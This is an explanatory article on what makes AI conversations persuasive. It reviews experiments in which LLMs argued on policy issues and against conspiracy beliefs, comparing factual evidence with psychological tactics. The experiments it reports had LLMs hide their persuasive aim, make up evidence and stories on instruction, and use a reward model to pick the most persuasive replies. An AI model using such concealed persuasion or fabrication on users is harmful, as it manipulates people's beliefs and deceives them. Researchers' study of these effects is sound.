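# What makes AI conversations persuasive: factual evidence compared with psychological tactics

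## What are the rival explanations, and how can an experiment tell them apart?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or intend to do. Most current research concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can hold a conversation. In experiments, a few minutes of typed conversation with an LLM shift people's opinions on politics or conspiracy theories considerably. The model may persuade people with facts and arguments, with warmth and flattery, with stories, or with made-up evidence. Which of these it relies on affects who can be persuaded, because a sound argument can change an expert's mind, while an invented statistic only works on people who don't check it.

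### A typical experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether an LLM can win support for a 20-mile-an-hour speed limit on residential streets. Participants join through an online survey platform. Each rates agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 and writes a few sentences explaining the rating. Chance then decides who goes into which group. People in the treatment group chat with an LLM whose instructions, which they do not see, tell it to argue for the limit. People in the control group have no persuasive conversation, or chat with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the proposal again. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

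persuasive effect = average final opinion (treatment group) − average final opinion (control group)

Researchers usually adjust for the first rating as well, which sharpens the estimate because where people start predicts much of where they finish.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed this procedure with 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Conversations could run from two to ten turns, and participants earned their fee after two, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

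*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) adapted the design to conspiracy beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, an LLM condensed it into a single statement, and they rated their confidence in it before and after a conversation in which the AI argued against it. The results include only people who started at 50 or above. This selection makes a control group essential, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. In the second of the paper's two experiments, control participants talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 in the treatment group.

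An effect of 10 points means that the treated group's average is 10 points further along the scale than the control group's, for example at 55 rather than 45. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, the standard treatment lowered belief by 10.9 points on average, and 52 of the 315 people who had started above the midpoint (16.5%) finished below it. Those people started out strongly convinced, at about 80 on average. On a policy question where many people start near 50, the same shift would probably move more of them across the midpoint.

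Points on different scales are hard to convert into one another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones. Some measured support for a policy, some measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, and some only had people rate how persuasive a message seemed.

Dropouts can distort the result too. If irritated people abandon the persuasive conversation, those who remain will look easier to persuade than people in general. In the second conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of the treatment group left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Costello and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the effect remained large.

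### The candidate mechanisms

The speed limit can serve to illustrate each of the main explanations.

| Mechanism | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many facts | Makes a large number of fact-checkable claims: statements specific enough to verify, whether or not they are true | It gives casualty figures for six cities, stopping distances at each speed and the price of new signs. |
| Tailored counterargument | Answers the reasons the person has given | A participant objects that her commute will take longer, and the model works out how many seconds she would lose. |
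| Profile-based personalisation | Adapts its message to data about the person, such as age, party or personality | Knowing that a participant is 70 and retired, it dwells on the safety of older pedestrians. |
| Rapport | Offers warmth, validation and attentive listening, so that the person feels understood | It asks what the traffic is like on his street and repeats his worry back to him before it argues. |
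| Flattery | Praises the person, or agrees with them regardless of the facts (sycophancy) | It calls her objection one of the most thoughtful it has come across. |
| Stories and emotion | Uses a narrative or an appeal to feeling | It describes a father taking a phone call from the hospital. |
| Moral reframing | Argues from moral values the listener already holds | To someone who prizes order and tradition, it presents the limit as a return to streets where neighbours look out for one another. |
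| Fabricated evidence | Invents facts or sources | It cites the results of a trial in a town that never held one. |

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. In practice the categories overlap. A reply about somebody's commute will probably contain figures, and an invented trial looks real to anyone who does not look it up. Deep canvassing, which political campaigners use on doorsteps, combines non-judgmental listening with an exchange of personal stories, so it belongs in two rows.

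Costello and colleagues point out rival explanations that don't involve tactics. People may defer to an AI because they think of it as neutral and knowledgeable, or the back-and-forth of a conversation may wear down their objections regardless of its content. The measurement may also be misleading. In the original procedure, the statement that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited for their belief, so they might have lowered their second rating only because they accepted that one piece of evidence was bad. To check this, the team had the summarising model leave participants' evidence out of the statement. Belief still fell, by 13.3 points, which makes this explanation hard to sustain.

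### Two theories of who responds to what

Long before LLMs, psychologists developed theories of when arguments persuade people and when something else does, the best known of which is the elaboration likelihood model. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean careful thought about information relevant to an issue. It gives the example of a treasury secretary who proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults a tax attorney and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules, while another trusts the secretary. The first has taken the central route, where his judgment depends on the merits of the arguments. The second has taken the peripheral route, where he relies on a cue, a feature of the situation such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness, instead of weighing the arguments.

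How much a person relies on the central route depends on their motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them directly, and their ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge and freedom from distraction. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so the less closely people scrutinise the arguments, the more cues influence them. The theory also holds that opinions changed through careful thought last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to later counterarguments.

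In the classic test, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*) varied whether a magazine advertisement contained strong or weak arguments and whether famous athletes or ordinary citizens endorsed the product. Argument quality had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, while the endorser had more effect on those who were less involved.

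The number of arguments can itself be a persuasive cue, which complicates explanations of AI persuasion. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, describes a 1984 experiment in which students read three strong arguments for raising tuition fees, three weak ones, or all six. Students who believed the rise would affect their own university judged the arguments on their merits, while those who believed it concerned a distant university went by the number of arguments, treating more as better. An LLM that produces twenty facts in nine minutes could be persuading people by either route, since they may weigh each fact as a reason or simply be impressed by how many there are.

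An older study suggests that people's knowledge of a topic determines whether they respond to the length of an argument or its quality. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985), 120 students listed what they knew and had done about environmental preservation. One to two weeks later, they read an interview with someone who argued against it. The arguments were strong or weak, and long or short, but the long versions used about twice as many words to give essentially the same information. Students who had listed little moved further after the long version, to about 5.4 on a 15-point scale, against 3.9 after the short one. Students who had listed a lot responded to quality instead of length, reaching about 4.0 after strong arguments and 2.8 after weak ones. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and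 the overall tests of whether knowledge changed the effects of quality and length both missed the usual threshold of significance. The researchers also measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so the better-informed students may also have cared more about the issue.

The theory makes only loose predictions about warmth and emotion. A good mood can serve as a cue, but Petty notes that it can also affect how people interpret the evidence, change how hard they think, or itself count as evidence. So if a friendly LLM persuades more than a cold one, that alone does not show that its listeners stopped thinking. Unless an experiment also varies or measures how carefully people think, the theory can explain almost any result.

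Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that targets of persuasion learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. The simplest prediction is that people resist once they recognise such an attempt, and much of the evidence from consumer research supports this. In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most results show more coping and less favourable views of what marketers do, although the findings vary considerably. But coping does not always mean resisting, because someone who recognises a tactic may decide that it is fair. *Beyond Skepticism*, by Isaac and Grayson, reports four studies in which persuasion knowledge could make the persuader more credible.

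Hölbling and colleagues link the two theories by saying that people who notice an attempt to persuade them often start to examine the message more closely. If so, telling participants about the AI's aim should reduce the effect of flattery far more than the effect of a good argument. It is still a guess that what holds for shoppers also holds for chatbot users. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and with what marketers hope to gain from them. Few people have had comparable practice with an LLM that is following somebody else's instructions.

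### Separating the mechanisms

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary the mechanisms within a single experiment, because studies by different teams differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to settle the question. Hölbling and colleagues compared twelve estimates of how persuasive AI is relative to humans. When they tested the LLM, the subject matter and the conversation format separately, none of them significantly explained the differences. A model that combined all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but this close fit is weak evidence because it rests on only twelve data points.

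The most direct way is to randomise the strategy. In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the LLM one of eight instructions, picked by chance:

- present plenty of facts and evidence
- listen first and argue afterwards, as in deep canvassing
- tell stories
- show that other people, especially similar ones, support the position
- appeal to the listener's own moral values
- use the rhetoric of British parliamentary debates
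- choose freely among all of these
- simply be as persuasive as possible

Because the instructions are assigned at random, the groups are alike on average at the start, and a reliable difference between them at the end must come from the instructions. It is less certain that the difference comes from the tactic an instruction describes. An LLM that spends its opening turns asking questions has fewer left for arguments, and these conversations averaged only seven turns. If deep canvassing does badly, listening may be useless, or it may help less than the arguments it replaced would have. The result also depends heavily on how well the LLM performs the tactic, so a poor result for storytelling may only mean that the LLM told its stories badly.

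The comparison group also affects what an experiment measures. To test personalisation, the same team gave some LLMs the participant's rating and written reasons in advance. But participants in the other group could still state their own reasons during the chat, and the LLM could answer them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving the LLM this information in advance, which may be much smaller than the effect of fitting an argument to a person.

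An ablation works in the opposite direction, starting from a conversation that persuades and removing one ingredient. Costello and colleagues made one version in which the AI could use no evidence or reasoning, one in which it was told to inform and not persuade, and one in which it gave short answers. In two further versions they left the AI's instructions alone and changed what participants heard, telling some that the AI would try to change their minds and others that they were entering a debate. In the second experiment they replaced the conversation with a single message. If the effect shrinks, the missing ingredient mattered. If the effect survives, the ingredient was not necessary, but it may still have contributed to the original effect, because the remaining ingredients may have made up for its loss. An ablation can also miss small contributions. With 127 to 137 people in each of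 the first five versions, the team had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, so they would probably have missed an ingredient that contributed three points.

In both designs, an instruction about one tactic changes the whole conversation. When Costello and colleagues had a second LLM rate what the AI wrote, they found that banning evidence lowered factual rebuttal by 1.90 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) and the citing of sources by 0.77. It also raised storytelling by 1.83 and appeals to harm and empathy by 0.58. Because the LLM replaced evidence with analogies and feelings, the experiment compared a factual conversation with an emotional one. Ideally, it would have compared the factual conversation with the same conversation without the facts. Asking for short answers halved the number of words, but it also cut the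 number of claims by about a third and reduced rapport by 1.12 standard deviations. The team therefore treats "facts" as a bundle of specific claims, sources and precision whose separate effects their experiment could not measure.

After an experiment, researchers can use a mediation analysis to try to separate the effects of features that an instruction changed together. They count or rate one feature in every conversation, then estimate *a*, how much the instruction changed that feature, and *b*, how much additional opinion change is associated with each unit of the feature among people whose LLM had the same instruction. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the part of the instruction's effect that supposedly runs through the feature. For example, if an instruction adds 15 claims to a conversation and each extra claim is associated with 0.2 points of extra opinion change, the estimated effect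 through claims is 15 × 0.2 = 3 points.

This is the weakest of the three methods, because randomisation prevents confounding in *a* but not in *b*. Participants influence how many facts they receive. A curious participant who is already half persuaded may ask many questions, receive many facts and change their mind, while a hostile one gives a few short replies and leaves. The number of claims would then rise with opinion change even if the facts themselves had no effect. Messages with more claims are also often longer, more specific and better sourced, and statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate the effects of these features.

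Two studies partly address this problem. Costello and colleagues analysed only the AI's first message, which participants had little chance to influence. Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages across their eight instructions instead of individual conversations, so that one inquisitive participant could not skew the result. However, the instructions differed in much more than how many claims they led the AI to make.

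The better remedy is to randomise the suspect feature. In the same study, the more persuasive conditions also tended to produce more false claims. That could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that an LLM producing more facts gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore explicitly instructed the LLM in one group to use fabricated information, and compared that group with one whose LLM had only the standard instruction to present facts and evidence.

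## Does packing a conversation with facts make it more persuasive?

LLMs persuade people more when instructed to argue with facts and evidence than when instructed to listen, tell stories or appeal to moral values. The best evidence comes from a large UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The team also found that strategies with more fact-checkable claims tended to change opinions more, and concluded that information density is a key driver of AI persuasion. The ranking of the instructions is fairly solid, but the conclusion about information density is less certain because the experiment never varied the number of claims on its own.

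### The three studies

The experiment consisted of three studies run from December 2024 to May 2025. In all, 42,357 different people took part, and the total of 76,977 participants counts many of them more than once. In the first part of study 1, people discussed one of ten policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, with one of 13 models. In the second part, everyone in the treatment group talked with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the list of policies grew to almost 700. Study 2 tested extra training designed to make models more persuasive. Study 3 compared four commercial models: two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5, and Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

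Participants rated how far they supported their policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Their opinion score is the average of the three ratings, with the second reversed. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about harmless subjects such as cats, dogs or working from home.

The persuading LLM was instructed to conceal its aim and, if someone already agreed with the policy, to strengthen their agreement. The average effect of 9.4 points therefore includes both winning people over and reinforcing existing support. Among people who initially opposed the policy, the effect was 15.2 points.

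Some participants read a 200-word message written by an LLM instead of talking to one. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did, so reading a message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and they were not a representative sample of the UK. The main results barely changed when the team weighted them to match the census by age, sex and education. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after random assignment, too few to affect the results much.

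### How the strategies ranked

The plain instruction told the LLM to be as persuasive as possible. The information instruction was much more detailed. It told the LLM to lead with its strongest evidence, favour facts the person was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and experts, correct misconceptions, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Conversations under the plain instruction shifted opinion by 8.34 points, and those under the information instruction shifted it by 10.60 points, 27% more.

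The table shows how many points each strategy scored above or below the plain instruction. The last two columns cover study 3, where the differences were largest.

| Strategy | Against plain instruction, all studies | Against plain instruction, study 3 | Claims per conversation, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
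| Parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms (others support this) | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Across all the studies, social norms and storytelling did about as well as the plain instruction, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did reliably worse. The information instruction came first in three of the four sets of conversations. The other set, the first part of study 1, included many small models. In that set, the debate instruction beat the plain one by 1.97 points and the information instruction beat it by 1.41.

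An LLM that could choose freely among all the strategies was less persuasive than one that had to stick to facts. Apparently, either the models chose strategies poorly or switching between strategies made them less persuasive.

The ranking bears on an old dispute in political psychology. According to some theories, people reason mainly to defend their political identity, so facts don't persuade them and appeals to their values or their group work better. The rival view is that information shifts most people's opinions in the direction it supports, whatever they believed at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues side with the rival view, citing earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about. If facts work the same way here, the instruction's emphasis on new facts matters a great deal, because someone who already knows the subject will hear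 fewer facts that are new to them.

### How the team counted the claims

GPT-4o listed the checkable claims in every message the persuading LLMs had written, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about seven for every ten messages.

To test these counts, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One checker's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at 0.69, so deciding where one claim ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgment. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test can't show whether the counts are equally good for messages from Grok-3 or from a small open model with a different style.

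In another check, which didn't rely on counting facts, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" after the conversation. Strategies that scored higher on this question also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports the results from counting facts, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect, because changing their minds may itself lead people to say they learned a lot.

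### What an extra claim is worth

To relate claims to persuasion, the team averaged the number of claims and the final opinion for each of the eight strategies in each of the four sets of conversations, which gave 32 pairs of averages. They then estimated how much opinion rises with each additional claim, allowing for differences in the general level of opinion between the sets.

The answer was 0.30 points per claim, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38. Suppose one strategy produces 25 claims in a conversation and another produces 10. The predicted difference in persuasion is

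(25 − 10) × 0.30 = 4.5 points.

The correlation, calculated separately, measures how closely the pairs follow the pattern, not how steep the pattern is. It was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Both intervals are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. Tens of thousands of participants make each average precise, but there are only eight strategies to compare.

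The paper's supplement allows a rough test of the slope, because it gives each model's results in study 3 under the information instruction and under the other seven instructions combined. Each prediction in the table is the number of extra claims multiplied by 0.30.

| Model | Extra claims under the information instruction | Predicted extra persuasion | Observed extra persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
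| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

All four models became more persuasive when they made more claims, but the gain per claim varied, from 0.36 points for GPT-4.5 to 0.13 for Grok-3. Some of this variation is noise, though Grok-3's shortfall is probably too large to be chance alone. With the information instruction, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model, and shifted opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and shifted it by 15.5. Further claims may add little beyond a certain point, or Grok-3's claims may have been worse, since fact-checking rated more of them inaccurate. The average gain of 0.30 points per claim therefore depends on which strategies and models were tested.

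Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in persuasion is associated with the number of claims. They used a machine-learning program to predict the average number of claims in each condition (a combination of study, model, training method, strategy and use of personal data). They then measured how much these predictions improved forecasts of people's final opinions, and compared this with the improvement from predicting opinion change directly from the conditions. The claim predictions gave 44% as much improvement across all conditions, and 75% as much among models that had received their final training from their commercial developers.

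These percentages describe differences between conditions, which are only a small part of why some people change their minds and others don't. They also include the effects of anything else that rises and falls with the number of claims.

### Training a model to persuade

Post-training offers another way to test whether models that make more claims are also more persuasive. In study 2, the team tried two post-training methods on two versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. The small version has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the large one has 405 billion.

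One method taught the model to imitate 9,270 conversations from study 1 that had moved people more than expected. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. It worked in three steps:

1. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
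2. Whenever a participant wrote something, the chatting model drafted 12 possible replies (20 in study 3).
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.32 points to Llama's average effect of 7.3, along with 1.15 claims per conversation. The commercial models gained only 0.80 points and 0.32 claims in study 3, and their persuasiveness did not detectably change in study 2. The team suggests that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less to choose from.

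Claims and persuasion rose together, which Hackenburg and colleagues present as further support for the role of information. But at 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Unless the claims the reward model favoured were several times as persuasive as ordinary ones, the model must have been selecting mostly for something else. It could not switch to a better strategy, because all the drafts for a given conversation followed the same instruction. It may have picked clearer or more relevant replies. It was also trained to predict whether people would enjoy the conversation, find the arguments strong and feel understood, so it had a basis for judging replies on more than their facts.

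The reward model raised the small version of Llama from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg concluded, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones. This is true of the model that wrote the replies, but the model that chose among them was itself a version of GPT-4o, so anyone copying the method on a laptop would still need a capable model to choose the replies.

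### Model size compared with training

Larger models persuade better, though size matters less than one might expect. The team measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Across all models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 extra points of persuasion. The figure was 1.83 in the cleanest comparison, among open models that the team had given identical conversational training. In study 1, the smallest of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, shifted opinion by 1.2 points, while the large Llama shifted it by 8.7.

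On that scale, the reward model's 2.32 points are about what an 18-fold increase in computation would add. Among the commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both probably much larger models.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o is especially informative because they are thought to be the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. It also made about three times as many claims. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions, so nobody outside the company can tell which change made the newer one more persuasive. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average.

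The 500 conversations whose combination of model, strategy and training looked most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points. The LLMs made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and a larger share of those 22.5 claims was inaccurate.

### Are the claims doing the persuading?

The strategy that appealed to social norms is the clearest counterexample within the experiment. In study 3 it produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the plain instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The debate instruction produced almost the same number of claims and did about two points better. The content of the claims evidently matters as well as their number. A figure for how many neighbours support a policy is as checkable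 as a figure for how many lives it would save, but it gives people a weaker reason to agree.

The information instruction also changed more than the number of claims. It called for new facts, named sources, replies to misconceptions and a clear, authoritative manner, any of which could persuade by itself. For example, an LLM that cites three studies in one message sounds like an expert. It is also unclear from the slope of 0.30 whether the facts worked by the central or the peripheral route.

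Length is another possible explanation. Conversations under the information instruction did not contain more messages than the others, and in study 3 they contained slightly fewer than those under the plain instruction. The facts may still have made each message longer, which message counts don't measure.

The low scores of the psychological strategies may also reflect poor execution. To check whether the models followed their instructions, the team had GPT-4o rate 1,000 conversations for the presence of every strategy. In each group, the strategy the model had been told to use scored highest. No human checked these ratings, and they measure only whether a strategy was present, not how well the model used it. The storytelling instruction, for example, asked for an authentic personal story about someone the LLM had recently spoken to online, and an LLM has to make that person up. Hackenburg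 and colleagues limit their conclusion to these strategies as current LLMs perform them, and note that listening may work less well when people think of an AI as lacking empathy.

In the two lowest-ranked strategies, deep canvassing and moral reframing, the LLM also had instructions to begin by exploring the person's views or values. For deep canvassing, it was told to hold back its evidence until it understood them. Both strategies may have suffered as much from starting the argument late as from a shortage of facts. Boredom is not the obvious explanation for deep canvassing's low ranking, because people in study 3 talked to that LLM for longer than average.

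Even so, deep canvassing worked. Its effect was about 6.8 points (1.53 below the plain instruction's 8.34), nearly two thirds of what the information instruction achieved. The LLMs using it made an average of between 0.9 and 2.5 checkable claims per conversation, depending on the study. Extra facts may well explain why one strategy beats another, but they can't account for most of the persuasion that all the strategies share. Some of that shared persuasion may come from reasons that the count leaves out. For example, an LLM might give a good reason by pointing out that a driver at 20 miles an hour has more time to react to a child in the road, but this may be too obvious to count as a fact-checkable claim.

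## What happens when the facts are taken away?

The most direct way to test whether an AI needs facts to persuade is to forbid it to use them. Researchers first did this to explain why talking to an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories, a result that influential psychological theories had not predicted. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20% after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the effect lasted at least two months. Compared with control groups, the drop was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 13 in the other.

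According to those theories, people hold conspiracy beliefs because the beliefs meet psychological needs, so counterevidence should have little effect. Earlier corrections had achieved little, especially with committed believers. The team suspected that these corrections failed because they were too weak or did not address a particular person's reasons. No human debunker knows the evidence on every theory a stranger might bring up, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or the moon landings, but an LLM can say something specific about nearly all of them.

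The 2024 experiments could not show that the evidence was what persuaded participants, because the AI was also fluent and polite, it wrote at length, and participants had read that it was neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

### Eight versions of one conversation

In the first experiment, 1,290 believers each had three rounds of chat with GPT-4. The table shows how far belief fell in each version, and what share of those who started above the midpoint finished below it.

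| Version | What the team changed | People | Average fall in belief (95% interval) | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| Inform only | The AI had to describe the evidence accurately, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Concise | The AI had to keep its answers as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
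| Debate | Participants read that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 15.0% |
| Aim disclosed | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 14.8% |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence for it | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 20.3% |
| Abstract statement | The rated statement left out participants' own evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 19.0% |
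| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

The early rating tested for another possible measurement problem. Explaining a belief in detail can expose gaps in it, so people who explained theirs first might already have been wavering when they rated it. Whether the rating came before or after the explanation made no detectable difference.

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. After adjustment for starting beliefs, it was 7.2 points less effective, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.4. The first experiment had no control group, but belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. Subtracting that leaves about 9.5 points for the standard conversation and 2.4 for the one without facts, or roughly a quarter as much. The 2.4 points could also be due to chance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs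 in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as having disappeared without counterevidence, which is only a slight overstatement.

The similar results in the other rows don't rule out smaller contributions from those features. For example, when participants knew the AI's aim, the conversation may have kept anywhere from half to all of its effect. The team also never removed two features together, so warmth, say, may have made up for a lack of neutrality.

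### How the model argued without evidence

The no-facts instructions banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other persuasion based on reasons. They also required the AI to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so participants talked with an AI that disagreed with them without explaining why.

GPT-4 mostly followed the instruction to avoid facts. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with 12.5 in the standard version, and cited a credible source in 2% of its opening messages, compared with 80%. It used analogies, stories and feelings instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it encouraged people to think about others, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11, compared with 54% in the standard version.

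In ratings of the opening messages, the no-facts version scored almost the same as the standard one on rapport, which here included validating the person and finding common ground. The inform-only version scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport but about the same on factual rebuttal. Removing the evidence therefore eliminated most of the AI's persuasive effect, while reducing rapport caused no detectable loss. This is the study's best evidence that rapport did not account for most of the persuasion. The inform-only version made more claims than the standard one, 33 per conversation against 26, which could have hidden a small loss from the missing warmth. But the concise version made fewer claims and showed less warmth than the standard one, and it was at least as persuasive.

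### What went with larger changes of mind

The team also looked for features of the AI's messages that went with larger drops in belief. They had GPT-4o rate each opening message on 16 strategies, then combined strategies that tended to occur together into five groups. The table shows how much further belief fell for each standard deviation increase in a group's score, among people whose AI had the same instructions and similar scores on the other four groups.

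| Group | Examples | Extra fall in belief, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Conflicting evidence, alternative explanations, logical flaws | 4.9 | 2.3 to 7.3 |
| Sources and experts | Credible sources, expert consensus | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| Rapport | Validation, shared values, patience | −0.1 | −2.2 to 1.9 |
| Harms and empathy | Effects of the belief on other people | −0.8 | −2.6 to 0.9 |
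| Stories and metaphors | Anecdotes, analogies | −1.1 | −2.9 to 0.8 |

This is a mediation analysis, with the weaknesses of that method, and its estimates cannot be taken literally. Added together, the estimates for the five groups imply that banning facts should have reduced persuasion by 16 points, twice the 8-point reduction in this part of the sample. The no-facts messages contained so much less evidence than the others that the calculation relies on a trend continuing far beyond the range of ordinary conversations. The ranking of the groups is more believable than the sizes of their estimated effects.

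The team had one LLM extract every factual claim from the AI's messages in both experiments and another sort the claims by type. Across 1,963 conversations, the number of specific empirical claims was unrelated to how far belief fell. Belief fell further when a larger share of the claims described what would follow if the theory were true, for example, that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. It fell less when a larger share were moral or political judgments.

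That seems to conflict with the UK experiment, where each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. But the UK figure comes from comparing whole strategies, while this one comes from comparing individual conversations, in which a stubborn participant may get more facts from the AI by continuing to object.

In their own explanations, participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. These answers are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people often don't know what changed their minds, and facts are a more flattering reason to give than charm. Participants whose belief had not fallen gave more revealing answers. Some wanted sources, and others mistakenly thought the AI had agreed with them.

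### One message, and a different speaker

The second experiment tested whether the AI needed a conversation to persuade people. It used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and recruited 903 believers, roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Some had the standard three-round conversation, some read a single message that answered the reasons they had given, and the control group chatted about something else.

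Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and by 14.6 after the conversation. Compared with the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Hackenburg and colleagues had found a somewhat larger gap on British political issues, where a message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Repeated exchanges may therefore add something, but an AI can change people's minds with a single message. The message also made fewer claims, 19 compared with 43 in the whole conversation. It was still a reply to one person's reasons, so the result doesn't show that a generic leaflet would work as well.

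Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, tested whether people were deferring to the AI because it was an AI. Costello and colleagues report that, in the same kind of conversation, people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on a special respect for machines. It could still depend on deference to experts in general, because both groups thought they were talking to someone or something well informed.

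In the 2024 experiments and the second 2026 experiment combined, people who trusted AI more moved further. But even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average moved 10.7 points more than comparable people in the control groups.

### Beliefs that facts can refute

Conspiracy theories are unusually well suited to factual argument. They are claims about what happened, and a web-searching LLM judged 70% of those in the first experiment to be false or mostly false. Among the people who held these false beliefs, the standard conversation lowered belief by 13.4 points and the no-facts version by 2.9, a wider gap than in the full sample. An AI arguing against a false belief has plenty of accurate evidence to choose from, so it is much less persuasive when it cannot use any.

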